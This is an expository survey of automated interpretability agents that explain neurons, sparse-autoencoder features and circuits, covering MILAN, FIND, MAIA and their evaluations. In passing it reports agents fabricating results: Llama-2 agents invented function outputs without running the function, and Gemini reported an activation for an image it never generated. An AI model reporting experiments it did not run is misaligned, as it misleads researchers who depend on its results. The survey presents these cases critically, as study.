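# Interpretability agents: from vision neurons to the features and circuits of language models

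## What are neurons, features and circuits, and what counts as explaining one?

An interpretability agent is a language model that investigates the inside of another neural network, the target model. It repeatedly chooses an experiment, reads the result and revises its explanation. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The first interpretability agents described single neurons in image models. Since 2025, researchers have also applied such agents to language models, where the agents mostly explain features and circuits.

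The main reason to automate this work is the labour it takes. A person can spend days on one neuron, and a single sparse autoencoder (a tool explained below) may contain 16,000 features, each needing its own explanation (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *SAGE*).

### Neurons in an image model

A neural network passes numbers through a stack of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function to it, often the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves other values unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is high.

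In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves. Each neuron responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation, and together the neurons cover all orientations. The researchers offered seven kinds of evidence, including these four. When they optimised an image to raise a neuron's activation, curves appeared in the image. The neuron's exemplars (the dataset images that activate it most strongly) showed curves at the expected angle, and images that activated it moderately showed less perfect curves. Synthetic drawings of curves also activated the neurons, while straight lines and sharp corners produced no strong response. When the researchers rotated an exemplar, the activation fell in one neuron and rose in the neuron for the next angle.

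The remaining three arguments concern connections between neurons. The incoming weights can be read as an algorithm for detecting curves, later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve detectors' output, and a version with every weight set by hand behaved much like the original. Even with this evidence, Olah and colleagues could not fully rule out that the neurons also respond to a rare second stimulus. This is a reason for caution when an automated system produces a one-line label from a handful of exemplars.

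### Neurons in a language model

Modern language models are transformers, and their input is text cut into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". A unit that responds to one token may therefore be responding to a fragment that no reader would recognise as a word.

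A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and carries one vector per token position through all its layers. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

Attention heads move information between positions. For a given token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it (the attention pattern), combines information from their vectors according to those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both sport and animals and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers, process each position separately. A language model's "neurons" usually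 means the units in these MLP layers, and each layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Because these contributions add up, a researcher can remove or replace the output of one head and see what changes downstream. The linear structure also means that one could rotate the entire residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to be meaningful, and meaning may lie along any direction.

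### Polysemanticity and superposition

MLP neurons have a special status because the non-linear function acts on each one separately. But many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to two or more unrelated patterns. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues checked that no subtle common property connects them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

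When neurons have several meanings, the connections between them are also hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. Multiple meanings also limit what automated labelling can achieve. Keller and Eisenmann report that when OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2, the explanations tracked the real activations well (a correlation of at least 0.8) for more than 1,000 neurons but failed for the vast majority.

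The leading account of why neurons behave this way is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in tiny networks that had to squeeze a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

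$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. With five features, two dimensions, and all features active most of the time, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero on most inputs, the network stored extra features along overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. A negative bias $b$ and the ReLU filter out small amounts of interference, and features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less.

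It is uncertain how far the toy results carry over to real networks, as Elhage and colleagues warned. There is suggestive evidence from InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal across neurons that mainly detect dogs.

A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, that never coincide and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model's average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so ordinary training would favour the mixed neuron. Because of this argument and failed attempts to train models with less polysemantic neurons, the researchers chose to leave the model unchanged and decompose its activations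 after training.

### Sparse autoencoders

The tool for that decomposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites the target model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Writers use "feature" loosely, sometimes for a property of the input. In work on SAEs it usually means one entry, or latent, of the dictionary, which has a direction and an activation of its own. Han and colleagues write the encoder and the decoder as

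$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the target model's activation vector, $f$ lists how strongly each feature is active, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, and the $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1,$$

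where the first term punishes a bad reconstruction and the second, the sparsity penalty, adds up the feature activations and so pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two.

A small invented case shows what the penalty does. Take a layer of three neurons and a dictionary of five features, and ignore the offsets. Three feature directions simply copy the neurons: $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The other two are $d_4 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which stands for French text, and $d_5 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, which stands for dates. On some token the neurons have activations $(1.2, 2.2, 0.8)$. All three are on, and the middle one mixes French with dates. A good encoder returns $f = (0, 0, 0, 2, 1)$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

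$$2\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8).$$

The list $f = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8, 0, 0)$ would rebuild it just as exactly, but its penalty is $4.2\lambda$, so training favours the list with two active features, whose penalty is $3\lambda$.

Real dictionaries are far bigger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest feature activations for each input. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses one layer's activations to reconstruct the output of a later layer, so its features describe a step in the computation.

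SAEs have not fully solved the problem they were designed for. Han and colleagues observe that many SAE features still respond to several distinct patterns. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what SAEs are good for, also review two large evaluations with poor results. Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE features did not beat classifiers built directly on the target model's activations, and plain prompting was better than SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered its priority for SAE research in response. Peng and colleagues reply that these tests all start with a concept someone has already named, whereas the strength of SAEs is finding concepts nobody specified. The distinction seems fair, and it leaves a use for agents that explain unlabelled features, but it offers much less support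 for using SAEs to control a model.

### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is the part of a model's computation that produces a particular behaviour, such as adding numbers or completing a sentence with the right name. Its parts may be neurons, features or components (whole attention heads and MLP layers). For a single prompt, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which shows the features that contributed to the output and how they influenced one another.

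Much of the evidence about circuits comes from interventions. In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. In activation patching, they replace a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. For example, a competent model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher runs a second prompt in which Mary gives the drink, records one attention head's output, and inserts it into the first run. If the prediction moves towards "John", that head carries information about which name should come next. In steering, researchers add a feature's direction to the activations to see how the output changes. In its best-known demonstration, Anthropic amplified a Golden Gate Bridge feature, and the resulting chatbot mentioned the bridge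 whatever the question.

### Three kinds of claim

"This feature is about reputation" could mean that text about reputation activates the feature (an input claim), that the feature makes the model write about reputation (an output claim), or that some larger computation uses the feature to keep track of reputation (a role claim). These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

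Most automated explanations are claims about inputs. Han and colleagues define an explanation as a description of the input patterns that cause a feature to activate. The natural test is to write new text and measure how strongly the feature activates on it.

Testing a claim about a feature's effect on the model's output requires an intervention such as steering. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used steering to check labels derived from activating inputs and found that they failed to capture this effect. Descriptions based on the tokens that a feature makes more likely did better on that test, and combining the two kinds of description did best overall. Some features have a simple effect on the output even though the inputs that activate them follow no simple pattern. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language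 Models* (2024) describes one that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Any explainer that saw only exemplars would struggle to describe it.

Bricken and colleagues say that in a good decomposition, a feature's effect on later layers should be consistent with the description of when it is active. SAEs are trained without regard to effects on the model's output, so examining those effects is a partly independent way to check a claim about which inputs activate a feature.

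A role claim describes what a unit does in relation to other units. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a two-layer transformer that computes the running fraction of tokens equal to "x". An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer aggregates the marks. Calling the head an aggregator explains little unless we know what it aggregates. The paper also distinguishes finding a circuit, which existing algorithms do fairly efficiently, from explaining its components, which people still do largely by hand.

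### One-shot labelling, fixed pipelines and agents

The simplest way to automate an explanation is one-shot labelling. A program collects evidence, usually exemplars, and a language model writes an explanation from it in a single pass. If the evidence fits two explanations, the model has to pick one without further evidence.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that can run further experiments with a one-shot version that can't. Both use Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuit components. The one-shot version received results from ten prompts, with randomly chosen counterfactual prompts for the patching. The agent began with some precomputed results, then in each round proposed three to five hypotheses and requested its next experiments, writing its own prompts where necessary. For example, it wrote a sentence about Sarah talking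 to Michael in a park to test whether a head responded only to giving. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Measured against published explanations, the two versions performed about equally well, and the agent had no consistent advantage.

A fixed pipeline falls between these. It is an automated procedure whose steps the designers set in advance, even if a language model carries out some of them. Many systems with "agent" in their name are fixed pipelines or close to it. *InterpAgent*, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), coordinates two subagents that each follow their own pipeline, and its system prompt forbids it to invent new tasks. SAGE, from Han and colleagues, is less constrained. Its language models write new test sentences based on earlier activations and then accept, reject, refine or retest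 each explanation, but every experiment consists of feeding in some text and measuring one feature.

Khan and colleagues' HyVE system also follows a preset order of observation, hypothesis and validation. But in the observation and validation stages, the language model plans its own experiment and writes the code, and it can use ablation, patching or a method the designers did not supply. HyVE is therefore an agent in the sense that matters for the evidence, because the language model chooses how to test its hypothesis.

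## How did the first agents investigate vision neurons, and how well?

### Captioning a neuron's exemplars

The first interpretability agents grew out of MILAN, a one-shot system that wrote captions for neurons in vision models. Earlier automated tools picked each neuron's label from a fixed list, such as a set of object categories. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced MILAN in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* to produce open-ended descriptions instead. One neuron they studied fires on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone, which no single category name captures.

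MILAN represents a neuron by its 15 strongest exemplars, each with a mask showing where in the image the neuron fired. Given this set $E$, it searches for the description $d$ with the highest score

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d).$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person who saw these image regions would write $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would write $d$ for any neuron. The second term favours specific descriptions over ones that fit almost everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "animals" has probability 0.3 given the exemplars and 0.1 in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.2 and 0.001. "Animals" scores higher on the first term alone. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value the researchers used, "animals" scores $-0.74$ and "grass near animals" scores $-0.23$, so the more specific description is chosen.

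To estimate these probabilities, the researchers needed examples of people describing what several image regions have in common. They collected 60,000 such descriptions, three for each of about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models, and trained a captioning network and a small language model on this dataset, called MILANNOTATIONS. On networks left out of training, MILAN agreed with the human descriptions better than earlier tools did. Its BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, was between 0.31 and 0.38, while the best earlier tool scored between 0.21 and 0.25. Hernandez and colleagues called this a sanity check on the learned models, not direct evidence that the method is reliable.

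MILAN also described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and for a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, it missed the cupcakes. One new picture of a cupcake could have exposed the second error, but MILAN had no way to get one. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for neuron explanations, adds that MILAN's need for a hand-collected dataset limits it on tasks outside that dataset.

### FIND: an agent that chooses its own inputs

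In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) let a language model gather its own evidence. Nobody knows the true description of a real neuron, so they built 2,275 functions whose behaviour they knew. The agent could run each function on inputs it chose, but had to describe it without looking inside.

A thousand of the functions take numbers, and some of these add noise or behave differently over one interval. Another thousand manipulate text, for example by reversing a word and replacing a letter. The remaining 275 imitate parts of a language model, with another model, Vicuna-13B, acting as the neuron. For an "entity" function, the researchers instruct Vicuna to answer 1 if a word relates to a hidden concept and 0 if it doesn't, and the function returns the probability Vicuna assigns to 1. A "relation" function might map each country to its capital, sometimes with a deliberate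 exception such as returning "undefined" for countries in Asia.

In one run, GPT-4 had to identify a hidden concept, which was road transport. It first tried six ordinary words, of which only "car" scored high (0.98). Next it tried four words for emotions together with "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001), and guessed that the concept was transport. The third round included "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (0.0004), and GPT-4 narrowed its guess to ground transport. After a fourth round, with words such as "motorcycle" and "helicopter", it concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This is nearly right, but the low score for "train" suggested that the concept covered roads and not railways, and GPT-4 didn't follow that up.

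The researchers scored the agent's written descriptions with ten tests per function, which they called unit tests. In each test, an evaluator model read the description and chose which of three input-output pairs fitted it (for entity functions, which of three words). Only one matched the real function, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For numeric and text functions, the agent also wrote code, and the researchers compared the code's output with the real function's.

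GPT-4 was the best agent, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code succeeded on 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the text functions. It often captured a function's overall behaviour but missed local details, such as a small region with different outputs. In one numeric example, GPT-4 tested every integer from −50 to 50. The output dropped from 8.05 at an input of 5 to 1.23 at an input of 7, but GPT-4's description placed the drop between −6 and 0. More experiments might not have helped, because the agent already had the right data and misread it. The Llama-2 models did worse and often invented outputs without running the function.

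The comparison with one-shot labelling was mixed. In the one-shot version, GPT-4 received the function's outputs on ten preselected inputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated, and could not run further tests. It scored 0.89 on entity functions, while the agent that started without exemplars scored 0.56. On relations, the one-shot version scored 0.74 and the agent 0.78. *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, a news article from the researchers' own laboratory, MIT CSAIL, reported that the agents outperformed existing approaches. On entities, however, this was true only of agents that began with exemplars, and it was not true of the GPT-4 agent even when it had them.

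The agent's weakness was that it tended to start its search with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a concept as narrow as arachnids. When the researchers gave it the ten inputs first and then let it experiment, it scored 0.89 on entities and 0.92 on relations. Compared with good exemplars alone, experiments therefore added nothing on entities but a good deal on relations, perhaps because some relations have exceptions that a few examples don't reveal.

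### MAIA's tools

The same group then built an agent for real vision neurons that could start from exemplars. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, named it MAIA and based it on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes both text and images as input. MAIA runs its experiments by writing short Python programs. These programs can pass any set of images through the target model and get back the neuron's activation on each one, with a mask that highlights the region responsible. They can also call several tools:

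- The exemplar tool returns the 15 images from ImageNet's validation set that activate the neuron most. (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.)
- The generation tool turns a text prompt into a new picture, using the image model Stable Diffusion v1.5.
- The editing tool generates a picture and changes one thing in it on instruction, using a model named InstructPix2Pix.
- The description tools send images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V that knows nothing about the current hypotheses. Their purpose is to limit confirmation bias.
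- The log stores the results MAIA will need in later experiments.

The prompt sets out a loop in which MAIA lists several hypotheses, writes code to test them, reads the results and updates the list. MAIA should stop only when several experiments have supported its answer, and then return a longer description and a short label. Because a neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, the prompt instructs MAIA to list all of them, joined by "OR". Within these instructions, MAIA decides which experiments to run and in what order. It often starts with the exemplars.

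### One neuron, step by step

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. MAIA first retrieved the neuron's exemplars, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. It proposed that the neuron might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties. It could not tell which from the exemplars alone, because a photograph of someone in a suit usually contains all three.

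MAIA therefore generated and edited pictures to test each hypothesis separately. In one experiment, it added a bow tie to an image of a human face, and the neuron's activation rose. The face and chin were there before the edit, so the result favours the neckwear hypothesis. Rott Shaham and colleagues also mention generated pictures of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, which test whether the wearer matters.

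This is a causal test of an input claim, and MILAN could not have run it. But its reliability depends on the edit, and InstructPix2Pix sometimes changed too much of a picture, altered the wrong object or failed to remove what MAIA asked it to remove. The researchers told MAIA to request replacements ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") instead of removals, which made these failures less common but did not eliminate them.

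### Tests on real neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision models: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels; and the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. For comparison, eight human interpretability researchers investigated a quarter of the neurons with MAIA's tools. They needed a median of seven interactions per neuron, and as many as 39 for the hardest.

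The researchers had no correct answers to compare against, so they tested whether each label predicted the neuron's behaviour on new images. For each label from MAIA, MILAN and the human experts, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven that should not. The resulting 42 prompts per neuron went into one pool. A second copy of GPT-4 then read one label at a time and picked the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least. The image model DALL-E 3 drew the pictures, and the researchers measured the neuron's activation on them. Pooling the prompts penalises incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but the label mentions only trains, the "unrelated" pictures may include a dog and activate the neuron anyway.

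The table shows how strongly neurons activated, on average, on the pictures that each method's labels predicted would activate them. Higher numbers are better, but the scales differ between models, so only numbers in the same column are comparable. CLIP-Dissect is a non-interactive method that uses CLIP to match neurons with concepts.

| Source of the label | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
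| MILAN | 2.99 | 1.03 | 2.79 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 | 0.44 | 3.36 |
| MAIA | 3.50 | 1.93 | 3.41 |
| Human experts | 4.15 | 1.97 | 3.29 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three models and came close to the human experts on two, but its lead over MILAN looks narrower in the results by layer. In ResNet-152, nearly all of that lead comes from the last group of layers, where MAIA scored 7.10 and MILAN 5.41. CLIP-Dissect also scored 7.10 there, without running any experiments. In DINO, one of the six layers tested accounts for over three quarters of the lead.

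The test might also leave out a stimulus that every label missed, because all its pictures come from prompts based on the competing labels.

In a separate experiment, human volunteers read a description and chose which of four sets of ImageNet photographs strongly activated the neuron. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. For ResNet-152, volunteers were right 66% of the time with MILAN's descriptions, 79% with MAIA's and 85% with the experts'. For DINO, the figures were 48%, 67% and 81%. By this measure, MAIA's descriptions were more useful than MILAN's, but the experts' were still considerably better for DINO.

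### Synthetic neurons

Following FIND's approach, the researchers also built 85 synthetic vision neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. Each combines two existing models. Grounded DINO finds objects that match a text description, and SAM outlines them. The synthetic neuron returns the outlined region and uses Grounded DINO's confidence as its activation, so MAIA can test it the same way it tests a real neuron.

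The researchers used concepts from MILANNOTATIONS to make three types of neuron. The simplest respond to one concept, such as stripes. Polysemantic neurons respond to either of two concepts, such as dogs or cars. Conditional neurons respond to one concept only when another is present, for example to a dog only if there is also a leash.

Human judges saw the correct label next to two competing descriptions and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the human experts' in 53%. But they preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83% of trials. The experts labelled only a quarter of the synthetic neurons, so the 73% and 83% are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap between them is a reason not to treat the 53% as proof that MAIA matched the experts.

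These neurons are also easier to investigate than real ones because they can only represent concepts that Grounded DINO and SAM can detect reliably. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that this excludes edge detectors and neurons that respond to a visual pattern shared by different objects, such as the spoke-like pattern of flower petals and bicycle wheels.

### Did the experiments help?

Unlike MILAN, MAIA can run experiments, but it also uses a different underlying model, so its better results don't show which difference was responsible. An ablation study gives some evidence that experimenting helped, because MAIA's labels became less accurate on average when the researchers removed either the exemplars or the ability to make new images.

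Better evidence comes from a practical task. The researchers trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, on pictures of four dog breeds, with each breed usually shown against its own kind of background. The classifier learned to rely partly on the backgrounds, so its accuracy was only 73.1% on test pictures that paired breeds and backgrounds differently. The researchers chose 50 informative neurons from its final layer. MAIA tested whether each one responded to a breed regardless of the background, and kept 22. A new classifier using only those neurons reached 83.7%.

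When GPT-4V labelled the same 50 neurons from their exemplars alone, the 23 neurons selected using its labels gave 69.0% accuracy, worse than the original classifier. MILAN's captions gave 78.6%. Since MAIA also ran on GPT-4V, its experiments probably account for much of the gap between 69.0% and MAIA's 83.7%. This is a single result on an artificial dataset, and the task suits an agent unusually well, because an agent can edit a picture to test whether a neuron responds to the dog or to the snow behind it, which is unclear from exemplars alone.

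### Where MAIA went wrong

MAIA sometimes stopped too early. In one case it generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron more than any exemplar had, then wrote a label specific to that scene without checking whether something more general explained the response. Its prompt told it to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than in previous experiments, which may have encouraged this mistake. An agent that follows this rule pays most attention to images that set new highs and little to moderate responses or failures, which often show that a label is too narrow.

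MAIA's performance also depended heavily on the underlying model. The researchers tried Gemini 1.0 Pro and the open model LLaVA-NeXT in place of GPT-4V. Both tended to describe the pictures instead of revising their hypotheses, and both copied example experiments from the instructions. Gemini once reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat picture it had never generated. Rott Shaham and colleagues concluded that MAIA still needed human supervision and warned that its failure to find a problem is no evidence that the problem is absent.

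### The 2025 re-evaluation

A less favourable comparison came from another group. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, argued that most evaluations ask the wrong question. They check whether a label matches the images that activate a neuron most, and ignore whether it accounts for weaker activations or whether every image that fits the label activates the neuron. The researchers measured the correlation between the neuron's activations and the presence of the labelled concept across a whole dataset $D$:

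$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation on image $i$, $c_i$ indicates whether the concept appears in it, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations. If a neuron fires strongly for golden retrievers and weakly for all other dogs, the label "golden retrievers" would do well in a test like MAIA's but may have a lower correlation than "dogs".

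Having people check every image would have cost about $600 per explanation. The researchers instead showed two raters 90 images per explanation. They mostly chose images that had a high activation or were likely to contain the concept, because ratings of those images were more informative, and then corrected for the uneven sampling. This cut the cost to $0.72 per explanation.

The researchers reran MAIA with GPT-4o, which was newer and cheaper than GPT-4V. Describing 100 neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 cost about $65, and describing 100 from a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, cost about $116. Those sums include repeat runs for about 10 and 20 neurons, respectively, because the first attempt produced no description. At that rate, describing all 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer would cost about $1,300. The researchers estimated that the layer would take MAIA about 255 hours, compared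 with five minutes for CLIP-Dissect.

MAIA's extra expense did not lead to better labels. Oikarinen and colleagues first ran an automated comparison of simple explanation methods, in which MAIA beat MILAN on both models, as in the original MAIA paper. They then had human raters evaluate the five best methods. MAIA came last on ResNet-50 and third on the vision transformer. Averaged over both models, it was third with a correlation of 0.125, behind Linear Explanations (0.195) and CLIP-Dissect (0.160). The other two methods scored 0.122 and 0.120, too close to MAIA for the order to mean much.

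Oikarinen and colleagues gave two likely reasons. MAIA looks mainly at strong activations, so its labels are often too specific. The quality of its labels also varies more from neuron to neuron than with simpler methods. Both reasons fit the problems that Rott Shaham and colleagues had already described.

There are reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Two of the researchers had developed Linear Explanations, the winning method. The version they tested learns from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. The evaluation also used SigLIP to select images and, in one version of the analysis, to help interpret the raters' answers. Linear Explanations still came first when SigLIP wasn't used to interpret the answers, so this overlap probably doesn't explain the result. A stronger objection is that MAIA's prompt asked for the concepts that *maximally* activate a neuron, while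 the study scored it on the whole range of activations. The study also covered only late layers of two ImageNet classifiers. Still, someone who wants to know what a neuron responds to usually cares about its ordinary activations as well as its highest ones, and a much cheaper method did better than MAIA for that purpose.

### The vision agents that followed

Later systems kept MAIA's basic design but changed its components. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduced SAIA, which looks for the visual attributes a model depends on. SAIA can write several blocks of code per experiment and reuse variables from earlier ones, whereas MAIA at first had to fit each experiment into a single function. SAIA can also run on newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

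*AnyBottle* (2026) reused MAIA to label visual concepts from sparse autoencoders. It runs the agent on local vision-language models with a shortened system prompt and tells it to conclude after 25 rounds. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues tried three open models as MAIA's base and found that the models failed to write working code and lost track of the images. They also suggested that methods based on language models might do better on sparse-autoencoder features than on neurons, because a feature with fewer meanings is easier to describe from the examples that activate it most strongly.

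## What becomes harder, and what easier, when the inputs are text?

MAIA had to generate or edit a picture to test a hypothesis about a vision neuron, and its image editor sometimes altered the wrong thing. An agent that studies a language model can write a sentence and change one word without altering the others. These experiments are easier to run and more precise, but their results can be harder to interpret because one word has several properties at once, and a unit in a language model may respond to something much earlier in the text or influence a word that comes much later.

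### Writing text and measuring the response

A language model can turn a hypothesis straight into test sentences. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe an early method of this kind, SASC, which Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues built for any function that turns text into a number. A language model first summarises the short phrases that give the function's highest outputs. It then writes new text that fits the summary. The score compares the function's average output on this text with its average on unrelated text, measured in standard deviations:

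$$\frac{\bar f(\text{Text}^{+}) - \bar f(\text{Text}^{-})}{\sigma_f}.$$

SASC recovered the correct description for 88% of the functions whose descriptions the researchers already knew. It still recovered about 67% when they added a lot of noise or restricted the texts from which SASC drew its phrases. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures are too high, because the phrases came from the same dataset as the descriptions. The equivalent test for MAIA needed DALL-E 3 to generate the pictures, so a low score could result from a bad label or a bad picture.

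Measurement is also easier with text. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to explain neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a model that reads images and text together. For text, GPT-4o received each token with the neuron's exact activation on it. This was impossible for images because GPT-4o divides a picture into units differently from LLaVA, so it instead received pictures with a mask that was more transparent where the neuron was more active.

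Explanations were also harder to check on images than on text. GPT-4o could predict an activation for every text token, but it could not locate objects precisely enough to do this for an image. For images, Xu and colleagues instead used a segmentation tool, Grounded SAM 2, to outline whatever the explanation named, and counted everything inside the outline as 1 and everything outside as 0. Unlike their check on text, this method can't distinguish weak from strong activation.

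An agent can also ignore everything after the token it is measuring, because attention heads never attend to later tokens, whereas it can't rule out any part of a photograph this way.

### One edit, several changes

Image edits can be gradual, as when Olah and colleagues rotated curves. But no word lies halfway between "dog" and "cat", so an agent editing text has to replace whole tokens, and each replacement usually changes several properties. Swapping "doctor" for "physician" keeps the meaning much the same but changes the spelling, formality, word frequency and likely next words. If the activation then falls, any of these changes could be the reason.

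Tokenisation also complicates labelling. In an example from Xu and colleagues, LLaVA's tokeniser splits "doughnuts" into "d", "ough", "n" and "uts". The model has the whole word only at the last fragment, so a unit that detects doughnuts might activate most on "uts". A labeller given only the highlighted fragment could mistake this for a response to spelling. An agent can test for that with a word like "huts", but it must check that the tokeniser also splits off "uts" there. Replacing a word with one that has more tokens also shifts every later word, which matters if the unit responds to position, as Xu and colleagues say some text neurons may.

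### Explaining from exemplars and scoring by simulation

Most automated explanations of language models involve no new experiments. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard one-shot method, which uses three models:

1. The target model, GPT-2 XL, processes 50,000 texts, and the program keeps the 20 that activate the neuron most.
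2. The explainer, GPT-4, reads these texts with the activation on each token and writes a short explanation.
3. The simulator, also GPT-4, reads the explanation and some text without activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.

The score is the correlation between the true activations $a$ and the simulated activations $s$ across all tokens, $\rho = \mathrm{cov}(a, s)/(\sigma_a \sigma_s)$. Oikarinen and colleagues use the same measure for vision neurons, with images in place of tokens. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the true ones, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

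A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the explanation captures what matters to the rest of the model. Bills and colleagues therefore also defined an ablation score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}.$$

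AvgJSD is the average distance between two sets of next-token probabilities, $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, and $n$ is the neuron's activation. The denominator measures how much the output changes when the neuron is fixed at its mean activation $\mu$. An explanation scores 1 if using the simulated activations leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if it changes the output as much as using the mean does. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

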